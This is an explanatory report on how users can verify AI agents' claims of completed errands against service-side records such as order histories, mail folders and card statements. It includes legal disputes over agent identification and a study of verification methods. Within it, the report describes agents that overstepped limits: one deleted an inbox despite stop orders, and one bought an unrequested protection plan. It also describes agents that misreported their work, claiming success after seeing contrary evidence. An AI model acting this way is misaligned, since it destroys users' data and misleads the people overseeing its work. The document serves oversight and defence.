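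Even with better evidence that the agent acted, people can also still disagree about what the user instructed it to do. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. Nobody would need a log to know that the agent did this. The useful evidence would be a spending limit that he had approved and the other party could see. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions.

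Besides identifying agents, American Express promises to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, but only for specified agents. If an agent pays with a card already saved on a shopping site, as Operator did, the customer would have difficulty claiming the protection, even for the kind of mistake it covers.

### What reaches the cardholder

These schemes mainly supply evidence to companies. A card issuer could know that an agent made a payment and still show the customer only a shop's name, a date and an amount. Regulation Z does not require an American credit card statement to show who or what placed the order.

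A payment made with an agent's credential may look the same to the cardholder as one made with an ordinary saved card. The best place to check is the agent's own app, or any page where the card company lists the agents a customer has approved. If the bank's entry doesn't identify the agent, the customer can give the issuer the amount and time and ask whether the payment used an agent credential. The answer might help in a dispute, but an ordinary purchase alert would reach the customer sooner.

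A missing agent label would be weak evidence that a person made the payment, because the agent might have used an older method. A label is much stronger evidence that the agent made it, because the card company issued the credential to that agent. The label could still mislead if someone stole the credential, or if the user told the agent to buy the item and later denied it.

### Signed web requests

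Most of what agents do online involves no payment, so services also need a way to recognise them on ordinary pages. Browsers send each website a short text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. An agent could use it to identify itself, but any program can send any string, so a website cannot rely on it if the program's operator has a reason to lie.

Signed web requests are harder to fake than unsigned ones. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a general method for signing web messages in February 2024. A later proposal called Web Bot Auth adapts it to automated visitors. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, such as the site's address and the time, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A program without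 the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.

OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT agent signs its requests in this way, and Visa's protocol uses the same IETF method. A shop that checks the signatures could mark an order as placed through ChatGPT agent. The signature would show that the request came from OpenAI's systems, but would not by itself show what the user told the agent to do. The mark would help the user only if the shop put it in the order history.

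An agent that runs in the user's own browser is harder to identify by its signed requests, because they leave from the user's computer. If the provider put the same secret key in every customer's browser, someone could extract it and use it to sign requests from other programs. A separate key for each customer would avoid that problem but could make the customer easier to track.

Even when the technology works, the provider must be willing to make its agent recognisable. Amazon and Perplexity have disputed that choice for more than a year.

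### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and bar them from parts of its site that require a sign-in. Amazon alleged that Comet worked inside customers' signed-in accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not tell the agent's activity from a person's.

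In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" its efforts to identify the agent. Amazon said this interfered with managing security risks, and pointed to reports that attackers could manipulate Comet. It sued in November. In its public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with the restaurants they take orders for, and argued that agents should also respect a shop's decision not to take part.

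Perplexity took almost the opposite position. In its public reply, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, it argued that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and visits a site with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, according to quotations in a 2025 critique of the same title. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, arguing that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements Amazon shows its customers, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

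Both companies have commercial reasons for their views. Amazon has its own shopping agents, and Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* notes that it demonstrated one called "Buy for Me" in April 2025. Perplexity wanted to avoid a label that would let Amazon block its product. But for a user who wants to know what Comet did, the same label could make the shop's records much more useful.

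### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would likely show that it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had let the agent into their accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold eight days later, before it took effect.

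On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Its decision depended on how Comet works, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access to a computer, and the court read this to mean a person. It treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the one who had accessed Amazon.

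Under the ruling, therefore, the user is the one who acted, as an order history also shows. The court did not decide whether a customer who tells an agent only to look at kettles has authorised it to buy one, and it said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Ropes & Gray advises that the result might be different if the agent's provider contacts a site directly from the provider's own servers, which matters for agents that work in remote browsers.

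Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### The dispute in late 2026

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relied on contract law, not hacking law. The appeals court had left that option open by saying its ruling did not prevent Amazon from enforcing its terms of service.

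Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. When it launched the assistant, Meta had said that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon could therefore recognise at least some of Muse's visits, even though it said Muse had not identified itself. It may hold internal evidence of which visits involved an agent, although the order history it shows customers doesn't label them. Amazon has not published how often it misses an agent or mistakes a person for one.

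The block partly supports both sides. It confirms Perplexity's fear that a shop will shut out agents it can identify. It also suggests that staying unlabelled is an unreliable way to avoid being blocked, and that it leaves the user with poorer records in the meantime.

*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge in the suit against Perplexity indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Whether a shop can use its contract with customers to make their agents identify themselves is still undecided.

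## Can the agent change the records or stand between them and the user?

A label marking an order as placed by an agent would help only if the order was still in the history when the user looked and the page on the screen matched the shop's data. An agent in the user's session can interfere with both, and each kind of interference needs its own remedy. The agent may delete or hide an entry while doing ordinary work, or read the record and describe it wrongly. Software in the browser can also change what a page displays, although the known cases involve banking malware, not agents.

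### Who can remove each record

| Record | Written by | Can the account holder delete it? | Can an agent with the same access? | Where the user can read it outside the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent mail in Gmail | Google, with wording from the sender | Yes, permanently | Yes | Gmail on a phone, unless someone has deleted it |
| Facebook activity log | Meta | Yes, entry by entry | Yes | Another device, for entries that remain |
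| Google's device list | Google | No; a signed-out device stays listed for 28 days | No | Another device |
| PayPal's and LinkedIn's session lists | The service | Yes, by ending the session | Yes, by signing out | Another device, while the session is open |
| Amazon orders | Amazon | Only by closing the whole account | Only if it can also answer Amazon's confirmation message | Amazon's phone app |
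| eBay purchases | eBay | Users can hide them and bring them back | It can hide them too | Another device, after choosing "Show hidden" |
| PayPal payments | PayPal | Users can hide them but not delete them | It can hide them too | Another device; the card or bank entry, if there is one |
| Posted bank and card entries | The bank or card issuer | No | No | Phone app, alert or paper statement |
| Google Workspace event logs | Google | No, and administrators can't either | No | An administrator's separate sign-in |

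The agent can do whatever the account holder can, except where the service requires more than a signed-in session. Closing an Amazon account erases the order history, but according to Engadget's *How to cancel your Amazon account*, Amazon first sends a message to the customer's email or phone and closes the account only if the customer replies within five days. That safeguard is much weaker if the message goes to a mailbox the agent can open.

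Short of closing the account, customers can no longer hide an order, according to Amazon.

PayPal still lets users hide payments. PayPal's *How do I archive payments?* explains how to remove a payment from the Activity page and how to restore it. In *How to eliminate transaction activity log*, Maverick35 (2019) asked on PayPal's forum how to erase the log, and a PayPal moderator replied that users cannot delete or edit it because PayPal keeps it as a record of all purchases and payments. That answer is several years old, but the current help page also describes only hiding. A user who finds no payment on the Activity page should therefore check the archived list before concluding that the agent paid nobody.

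Banks have even less reason to let customers delete payments, since US and EU rules require them to tell customers about each one. Companies may also keep data that customers can no longer see. According to PayPal's *Can I delete my data if my account has been permanently deactivated?*, the company must keep some data for up to ten years after it deactivates an account.

Event logs are hard to alter, but some can be switched off. Google's administrators cannot delete log data, but a Microsoft 365 administrator can turn auditing off. An agent working in that administrator's browser might therefore be able to stop new entries even if it could not remove old ones.

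### Deletion in the course of a task

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment research at Meta, connected an agent to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program used in the Proton Mail case. Fortune (2026) quotes her post about telling the agent to "Confirm before acting" and then watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she repeatedly told it to stop and then had to shut it down from the computer it was running on.

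According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the incident happened because her inbox was too large. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text so the work can continue, which is called context compaction. Yue said the instruction to ask first disappeared during compaction. Before the incident, she had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but she wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

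How much mail Yue lost is unclear. Windows Central reports that she lost a large part of her inbox, while the AI Incident Database lists only a reported attempt by the agent to delete her emails. Both rely on Yue's own account. The case still shows that instructing an agent is a weak way to protect a record, because the agent had permission to delete mail throughout and only a sentence in its working text told it to ask first.

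In the same way, an agent that has lost part of its instructions could delete evidence of its own work, such as the email it had just sent to the landlord.

Drafts are even easier to lose. An agent may write a draft for the user to approve and then discard it. Google's *Gmail messages are missing* warns that users cannot recover a discarded draft.

Organisations have better ways of recovering mail, but the result can be incomplete. According to Google, a Workspace administrator can restore permanently deleted messages from a chosen range of dates, though they can take several days to reappear. The administrator cannot restore deleted spam or the labels on messages, so after a large clean-up the message to the landlord might come back without the label that grouped it with the rest of the correspondence.

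Some organisations also use Google Vault, which keeps mail under retention rules they set. Vault users can search and export older messages but cannot restore them directly to the mailbox.

### When the agent reads the record for the user

An agent can destroy evidence by deleting records, but it can also mislead the user about records that are intact. Many people will ask the agent to check the records because it is already signed in. They then get another report from the same model, as when Jarvis listed six emails from a mailbox that held 18 conversations.

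The invented figures from the opening section show how much it matters who reads the record. A user who reads it personally would be misled in only 0.1 per cent of uncompleted tasks. Suppose instead that the agent, which claims success in 10 per cent of those tasks, reads the record for the user and repeats half of its false claims. The user is then misled in at least 0.10 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of uncompleted tasks, 50 times as many. Nobody appears to have measured what share of their false claims agents actually repeat after reading the record.

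Asking the agent to look again is still worthwhile because it can help the agent finish the task, as in the *Experience Rot* tests. But the user has only the agent's word that it did.

Agents and other software may also find less information in order emails. Expense programs that took product names from Amazon's order emails have stopped working properly since the emails began giving only a category and usually a total, according to International Business Times. An agent that checks a purchase by searching the mailbox may now find only "1 Home item". If it reports that the email confirms a kettle, it must have got the word "kettle" from somewhere else, probably the user's request.

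The agent can give the order number and leave the page open, or supply a screenshot of it, so that the user can read the shop's own text in a few seconds instead of going through every record. A screenshot is a copy that passed through the agent's software, so it suits small purchases better than large transfers.

### Altered screens

Customers of German banks faced a stronger form of this problem in 2009, when criminals used malware that forged bank statements to hide its thefts (The Register, 1 October 2009). The security firm Finjan found the malware.

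In *New Banking Trojan Steals Data*, Mills describes a trojan that waited on an infected Windows computer until the customer logged in to the bank, then sent a transfer in the background. It removed the transfer from the list of payments on the customer's screen and showed the balance as if the theft had not happened. The bank's records still contained the transfer. The customer would discover the theft only by using an uninfected computer or a cash machine, or when the bank declined a payment for lack of funds.

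One-time passwords did not prevent the thefts because the malware worked inside the browser where customers approved payments. Finjan counted about 6,400 infected computers, and a few hundred customers lost nearly $438,000 in total over 22 days.

A browser agent needs some of the same abilities, but no published case appears to show a consumer agent altering a bank page to hide its actions. An attacker who took control of an agent would have a motive to do so, and the user might be unable to detect the change from that browser. Reloading the page would not help if the software altered it again.

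Ordinary changes to a page are a more likely cause of confusion. An agent might filter an order history to one month and leave the tab open. A user who later looked for an older purchase in that tab could think the record had disappeared.

### Reading the record on another device

In July 2012, ENISA, the EU's network and information security agency, responded to this kind of attack by advising banks to treat all customers' PCs as infected (ENISA, 2012). Krebs on Security (2012) quotes its further advice that banks check the amount and destination of certain transactions with the customer through a trusted channel, on a trusted device. The agency's examples were a text message, a telephone call and a card reader with its own screen.

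A user's simplest equivalent is the service's app on a phone that the agent doesn't operate. Reading the payee and amount, or the product and address, in the app takes about a minute.

The phone has to be separate in practice from the computer the agent controls. Many phones can show their text messages and notifications on a linked computer, where an agent with control of the whole desktop could read or dismiss them. ENISA also warned banks not to assume that smartphones are secure.

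Another person's account cannot always replace the user's phone as a way to check the records. Members of Amazon Family, Amazon's sharing scheme, cannot see each other's orders, so a spouse with a separate sign-in could not check the agent's purchase.

A stricter method takes much more effort. Brian Krebs, of Krebs on Security, urged small businesses to start the computer from a CD carrying a clean operating system whenever they used online banking. One reader called this impractical for 99 per cent of users, who would not close all their work and restart just to visit a bank's website. Krebs replied that victims were always interested, but only after losing six-figure sums. Someone who lets an agent run errands to save time is likely to decide that such a precaution isn't worth the effort either.

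Checking on a phone also doesn't protect against deletion. Google explains that there is only one copy of each email, so deleting a message on one synced device deletes it from the others. If the agent has erased the email to the landlord, the email will be missing from the user's phone as well as the browser.

### Alerts the agent cannot delete

An alert creates a second copy of the evidence, outside the account where the agent is working. If a shop emails its confirmations to a mailbox the agent cannot open, they stay there even if the agent hides the order or tidies the user's main mailbox. Alerts from a card company's phone app work the same way, as Fowler's did when Operator bought the eggs.

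The user has to set up another address, change the contact details on each service and remember to read the mailbox. Services often send password resets to the same address, so it needs strong protection. One advantage is that an agent that cannot open the mailbox also cannot answer messages such as Amazon's request to confirm an account closure.

Alerts can also lack detail. Amazon's order emails now do, and customers have no setting to restore the fuller versions. Alerts also cover only the events a service chooses to announce. Mail providers do not normally notify users of each email sent from their account, and automatic forwarding generally copies only incoming mail.

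### Read-only access

Limiting what the agent can do protects a record more reliably than telling the agent to be careful. An agent with read-only access can open the record but not change it. For example, Google lets an outside application request permission to read Gmail messages but not to send or delete them. Yue's agent could not have emptied her inbox through such a connection.

However, a read-only agent cannot do most errands. It could find the landlord's address but not send the email. One solution is to use separate connections, so that one agent acts and a different program with read-only access checks the result. The checking program cannot destroy evidence, but it can still misread the page if it relies on a language model.

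Read-only access also works best through an application's own connection, because an agent in the user's signed-in browser uses the user's permissions, and the service can't restrict it separately. The agent's software may offer to ask before certain actions, but that setting comes from the agent's provider, not the service that holds the record.

### Copies made before the session

An export taken before the session preserves what was there beforehand, but it cannot record what the agent did during the session. If an agent deletes 200 old emails, the export shows which emails they were and their contents, even after the mailbox's recovery periods end, when no phone app can. A second export after the session would also show what the agent added.

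Exports can take days or weeks, which makes them awkward for routine use. The file may hold years of private correspondence, and the user has to keep it somewhere the agent can't reach. The downloads folder is a poor choice if the agent also tidies files. For an organisation that uses Vault, a hold on the user's mail is simpler, because nobody can permanently delete the mail while the hold lasts.

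For a small task, noting a few totals may be enough. If a mailbox contains 4,212 messages before the session, 6 arrive during it and 4,198 remain at the end, then 4,212 + 6 − 4,198 = 20 messages have gone, apart from any that the agent sent. This check takes a few seconds and would have exposed a mass deletion like the one Yue described, but it would not identify the missing messages.

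## How should a user check a session against the records, and what does a missing record mean?

A message count can show that an agent deleted something, but to check a whole session the user has to compare the agent's report with the records item by item. Nobody appears to have tested a procedure for this on real accounts. The procedure below uses the auditors' method of matching in both directions.

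1. List the agent's claims, and write down what a correct record of each would contain.
2. Choose a service-side record for each claim.
3. Wait until the record has had time to appear.
4. Match each claim to a record by time, amount and counterparty, meaning the shop, recipient or payee on the other side.
5. Look for records from the session that no claim explains.

The details for the first step should come from the user's request, such as "a kettle, at most $40 in total, delivered to my home". Writing them down first also keeps the standard fixed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people work with Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows its steps. Participants often changed their idea of a correct result along the way, and one noticed an error in a list of recipes but accepted it.

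The agent's log of its steps is a poor source for these details. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that the most common error in their first study was a mismatch between the step an agent listed and the step it took. One agent's log gave 4 July as the start date of a trip, while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. In the Magentic-UI study, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a food order, but the cart in the browser held two.

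The wait for a record to appear may be half a minute for a sent email, minutes for a pending card entry, an hour or more for a Microsoft 365 audit log, and until the next billing date for proof that a subscription has stopped charging. A user can check the fast records right after the session and set a reminder for the slow ones. If a page fails to load, the user has learned nothing about the claim and should try again later.

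Each record should support only one claim. If the agent says it bought two $20 gift cards and the card account shows a single $20 entry, that entry can't confirm both purchases. Several records can support one claim, though, since an order that ships in parts can produce several card entries. A difference in amount or name may have an ordinary cause, such as a temporary hold or a charge listed under the payment processor's name, but the user should identify the cause before accepting the match.

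In the last step, the user takes the start and end of the session from the agent's trace and lists everything the services recorded in that period, allowing for lag. The user then removes the matched entries and their own actions. The card account and the inbox are good places to start because many services charge the card or send an email. A file the agent shared by mistake may appear in neither, so the user also has to check the services the agent visited, according to the trace.

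### The kettle task

Suppose the agent reports that it bought a kettle for $38, emailed the landlord and cancelled the streaming subscription. The user opens the records on a phone that the agent doesn't control. All prices include tax and delivery.

| Agent's claim | Record | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a kettle for $38 | Order history | The right kettle, at $38, going to the right address | True |
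| Emailed the landlord | Mail folders | The message in Drafts, with no scheduled time | False |
| Cancelled the subscription | Streaming account page | An active subscription with a renewal date | False |
| None | Order history | A $6 protection plan | Unexplained |

The card account has one pending entry, for $44, the combined price of the kettle and the plan. One of the three claims is true. Nobody requested the plan, and the agent did not mention buying it.

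A user who checked only the three claims might see the kettle at $38 and not read the next line of the order. They could still notice the discrepancy from the card total, which is $6 more than the agent reported and $4 over their limit.

The user has found the unsent message and a renewal date for the subscription, which are stronger evidence against the two false claims than a missing record would be.

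The user can now send the draft, cancel the subscription and ask the shop to remove the plan, starting with whichever has the nearest deadline. If the agent does this instead, the user also has to check the new claims in its second report.

### What a missing record proves

Suppose instead that the order history contained no kettle. Either the agent never placed the order, or it did and the order isn't visible yet. How likely each explanation is depends on three quantities:

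- p is the chance that the action happened, judged before looking at the record.
- c is the chance that the record of a real action is visible by now.
- f is the chance of finding a matching record even though the action didn't happen.

The user sees no record in two situations. The action may have happened without becoming visible, which has a probability of p(1 − c). Or it may not have happened and nothing else looks like it, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that the action happened, given that no record is there, is the first as a share of both:

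P(happened | no record) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

To illustrate the formula, suppose there are 1,000 sessions, with p = 0.8, f = 0.01 and c = 0.95. The agent placed the order in 800 sessions, and 40 of those orders are not yet visible. Of the other 200 sessions, 198 have no matching record. The user therefore finds no matching record in 238 sessions, but the order exists in 40 of them, or 17 per cent.

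If the user checks too early, when the history shows only half of the real orders (c = 0.5), 400 real orders are still missing from it. The history is then empty in 598 sessions, and the order exists in 67 per cent of them. A user who responds by asking the agent to try again will more often than not buy a second kettle.

A matching record is strong evidence that the order is real in both cases. With c at 0.95, the user finds a matching record in 760 sessions with a real order and in 2 without one, so the chance that the order is real is 99.7 per cent. With c at 0.5, it is 99.5 per cent. Checking early therefore has little effect on the strength of a matching record as evidence, but it can make a missing record almost useless as evidence.

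These results assume that f is small, which is reasonable for a kettle, because few people buy two in a week, but less reasonable for someone who orders the same coffee from the same shop every few days. If f is 0.3, a matching entry appears in 60 of the 200 sessions without an order, and the chance that a record the user found is the agent's falls to 93 per cent. Matching the order number or the exact minute, as well as the shop and the amount, lowers f.

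The meaning of a missing record also depends on how reliable the agent is. In the WebPageBench tests, only 1.4 per cent of one combination's "finished" signals were wrong. With p at 0.986 and c still at 0.95, there would be a 78 per cent chance that the order exists even if the history is empty. When a reliable agent's claim has no record, the error is more likely to be in the record than in the claim, so the user should check again before doing anything else.

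Waiting raises c only up to the record's completeness. If a log never records one action in ten, c can never exceed 0.9, and a user who finds no record after a month would still face a 29 per cent chance that the action happened. Once the retention period ends, c falls to zero and a missing record is no longer evidence either way.

A second record helps if its gaps have different causes from those in the first. If the order history and the card account each have c at 0.95, the chance that the order exists drops from 17 per cent when one is empty to about 1 per cent when both are. Two logs fed from the same source would not give that improvement, as Microsoft's customers found in September 2024. Checking the same log twice would not help either if it never records that kind of action.

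Services don't publish c, and even if a user finds all ten purchases they remember in the history, c could still be as low as 0.74. At that value, with the same p and f as before, a purchase missing from the history is about as likely to have happened as not. These numbers are only a guide to how much a missing order proves.

### An experiment with a 30-second deadline

A recent experiment provides real values for much of this calculation. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) had agents work on a live data service that stores files at several independently run sites. One task was to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. The other was to delete a file from every site. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama-3.3-70B, each attempted both tasks eight times, for 56 trials per task.

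The agents called software functions rather than clicking through web pages. A program with read-only access, running outside the agent's session, checked the service's state every three seconds for 30 seconds after the task began. The researchers decided in advance what it had to find. For the copying task, the number of bytes at the target site had to match the original file. The agent could not see the program's results, so they could not influence its report.

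In 33 of the 56 copying trials, the file arrived within 30 seconds. In another 4 it arrived later, and in the remaining 19 it never did, because the agent had not ordered the copy or had given the wrong destination. From these counts, one can calculate the chance that a file still missing at a given moment would never arrive.

| Seconds after the task began | Files that had arrived, out of the 37 that ever did | Chance that a file still missing would arrive later |
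|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 66% |
| 20 | 15 | 54% |
| 25 | 24 | 41% |
| 30 | 33 | 17% |
| 35 | 35 | 10% |
| 40 | 36 | 5% |

A missing file was no evidence against the agent at 10 seconds but nearly conclusive half a minute later. The same pattern should apply to an order history or a card account over minutes or days, but nobody has published the equivalent table for those.

### Agents that looked and still reported success

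The agents wrongly reported success in 21 of the 23 copying trials that missed the deadline. In 20 of those 21, the agent had read something back from the service before reporting, so a failure to check was not the main problem. Orzechowski and colleagues examined what each agent had read.

In six trials, the agent saw that nothing was at the target and reported success anyway. In five, it relied on a message that the transfer job had started, while the target still held no data. In four, it read the total size of the surrounding folder and mistook it for the file's size. Five more files arrived after the deadline, although the paper's timing data contain only four late arrivals. In the last trial, the agent didn't check the target.

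A computer-use agent might see a message in Drafts and report it as sent, treat "your cancellation request has been received" as a cancellation, or mistake an older order for the new one. Asking the agent to check its work does not rule out these mistakes.

In a further comparison, the researchers gave one group of agents the exact target, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking. Missed deadlines fell from 23 in 56 trials to 8. The agents still reported success in six of those eight, so the better instructions improved the work much more than the accuracy of the reports.

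### Checking once or until a deadline

Orzechowski and colleagues also compared several ways of deciding whether a task was complete. In the table, a task counts as failed if it missed the 30-second deadline.

| Way of deciding | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors or alarms from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
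| A language model reading the agent's trace | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the service's state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The language model avoided every false success, but it also refused 20 of the 33 successful copies and all 40 successful deletions.

A single reading of the service's state was almost perfect for checking copies, but it passed 9 of the 16 failed deletions as successful, possibly because a file can disappear from the listing while one of the sites still holds its data. Similarly, an email can be gone from the inbox but still be in the trash.

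Checking for a purchase too early produces a false alarm because the entry hasn't appeared yet. After a deletion, the user hopes to find nothing, so checking once in the wrong place can make a failed deletion look successful. Deletions and cancellations therefore need a second check, preferably in a different place, such as the trash folder or the next card statement.

The researchers used repeated checking until the deadline to define the right answer in this comparison, so it had no errors by definition. A better test was to let the separate program decide whether to accept an agent's report. It accepted 109 of 112 copying trials, half of them with a deliberate delay in the transfer, and later readings contradicted none of those it accepted. With this many trials, the true rate of contradiction could still be as high as 3.4 per cent.

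The study covers one storage service and two simple tasks with unambiguous results. Few household records are as clear as a byte count. The researchers also chose the 30-second limit, and a patient user would have been satisfied with the files that arrived a few seconds late.

### Wait or ask again?

A user who finds no record must either wait or ask the agent to repeat the work. In the copying trials without the deliberate delay, 29 of the 56 first attempts failed, and the program recovered all 29. It asked the agent again if the agent had not made a valid request for the right site. Otherwise it gave the service more time or looked again.

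Repeating the request rescued 16 trials, and looking again rescued 13. If the program had only waited, at most 40 of the 56 copies would have succeeded. If it had always repeated the request, it would have sent the agent back 13 times when it didn't need to. Copying a file twice does little harm, but an unnecessary second request for a kettle costs money.

The agent's trace can help the user decide whether to wait or ask again. If it contains a confirmation page with an order number, the user should wait, then give the number to the shop if the order still doesn't appear. If it ends at the basket, asking again is reasonable once the user has confirmed that the item is still in the basket.

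### How long a check takes

Checking the three claims in the kettle task, the card account and the rest of the session might take roughly six minutes. That allows a minute each for the order history and the mailbox, half a minute for the card entry, a minute and a half for the subscription and two minutes for unexplained records. A record that isn't ready yet adds another minute later.

No published study appears to have timed people checking an agent's report against service-side records, but studies have timed parts of the work. The blog post *Stop organizing your email into folders* reports that people took an average of 66 seconds to find an old email by searching and 73 seconds by looking through folders. It summarises *Am I wasting my time organizing email?* (2011), a field study of 345 people. A message from the last few minutes should be quicker to find because it will be near the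 top of its folder. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, found that approving a sign-in on a phone added nearly 8 seconds.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) asked 14 people to judge whether an agent's answers to eight web tasks were right. One task was finding the cheapest apartment on a rental site. Participants who ended with the correct answer took an average of 168 seconds with an ordinary interface, which showed the answer, links and the agent's steps. They took 130 seconds with a new interface that reopened the important pages and highlighted the evidence.

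Participants often missed the agent's mistakes. When its answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 61 per cent of trials with the ordinary interface and 68 per cent with the new one. They were clearly faster with the new interface, but the overall difference in accuracy could have been due to chance.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar with 12 employees of a technology company. With Magentic-UI's usual display, participants took 233 seconds to judge a result and were right 73 per cent of the time. With an improved display, they took 221 seconds and were right 77 per cent of the time. The improved display also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Tidy presentation of evidence can apparently reassure people without helping them find the error.

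Both studies used questions that required research, which are harder than comparing a price with an order page. They also allowed about five minutes per task, and few users would spend that long on an ordinary errand. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants said they wouldn't spend that long on low-stakes tasks.

### Which actions are worth checking?

A user should check a claim when the loss the check is expected to prevent is greater than the value of the time it takes. That expected loss is q × d × L, where q is the chance that the claim is false, d is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, and L is the loss that finding the error would avoid.

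As an invented example, suppose q is 0.1, d is 0.7, and the user values time at $20 an hour. A six-minute check then costs $2 and is worth doing if the avoidable loss is more than about $29 ($2 ÷ 0.07). A one-minute look at the order page costs 33 cents and is worth doing if the avoidable loss is more than about $5. A short check of one record can therefore be sensible when full reconciliation isn't.

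The avoidable loss usually differs from the price. If the agent buys the wrong kettle and the shop will take it back, the user has to make a trip to the post office. If it transfers $300 to the wrong bank account, the user may lose the whole $300. An email to the wrong person loses no money but may do the most harm.

For errands that are cheap and easy to undo, it is reasonable to skip the individual check and read through the card account once a week, which still leaves time to return goods or report an error. Payments to new payees, large purchases, messages to people who matter, deletions and changes to security settings deserve individual checks.

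Checking the record afterwards cannot prevent an irreversible action, so the user should also approve such actions beforehand. Zhou and colleagues modelled when an agent should stop for confirmation by comparing the time a check takes with the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In their test with 48 people, checks placed according to the model reduced task time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them.

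Those tasks were simulated and included filling a shopping cart and editing an image. The model counts only time and assumes the agent can redo a faulty step. When a step can't be redone, as with a completed transfer, the case for stopping first is much stronger than it is in the model.

Users don't know q for their own agent and errands, so it makes sense to check everything at first. Even twenty sessions without a false claim don't rule out a rate of about 14 per cent. After that, checking occasional sessions at random would help them notice if an update to the agent or a redesigned website had made it less reliable.

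A user who checks only the costly actions in the agent's report may miss the most expensive action in the session, because the agent may never have mentioned it. The $6 plan wasn't in the report, and neither was Operator's $31 order when Fowler's phone alerted him to it. The user should therefore look for large amounts in the card account even when the report contains only small ones.
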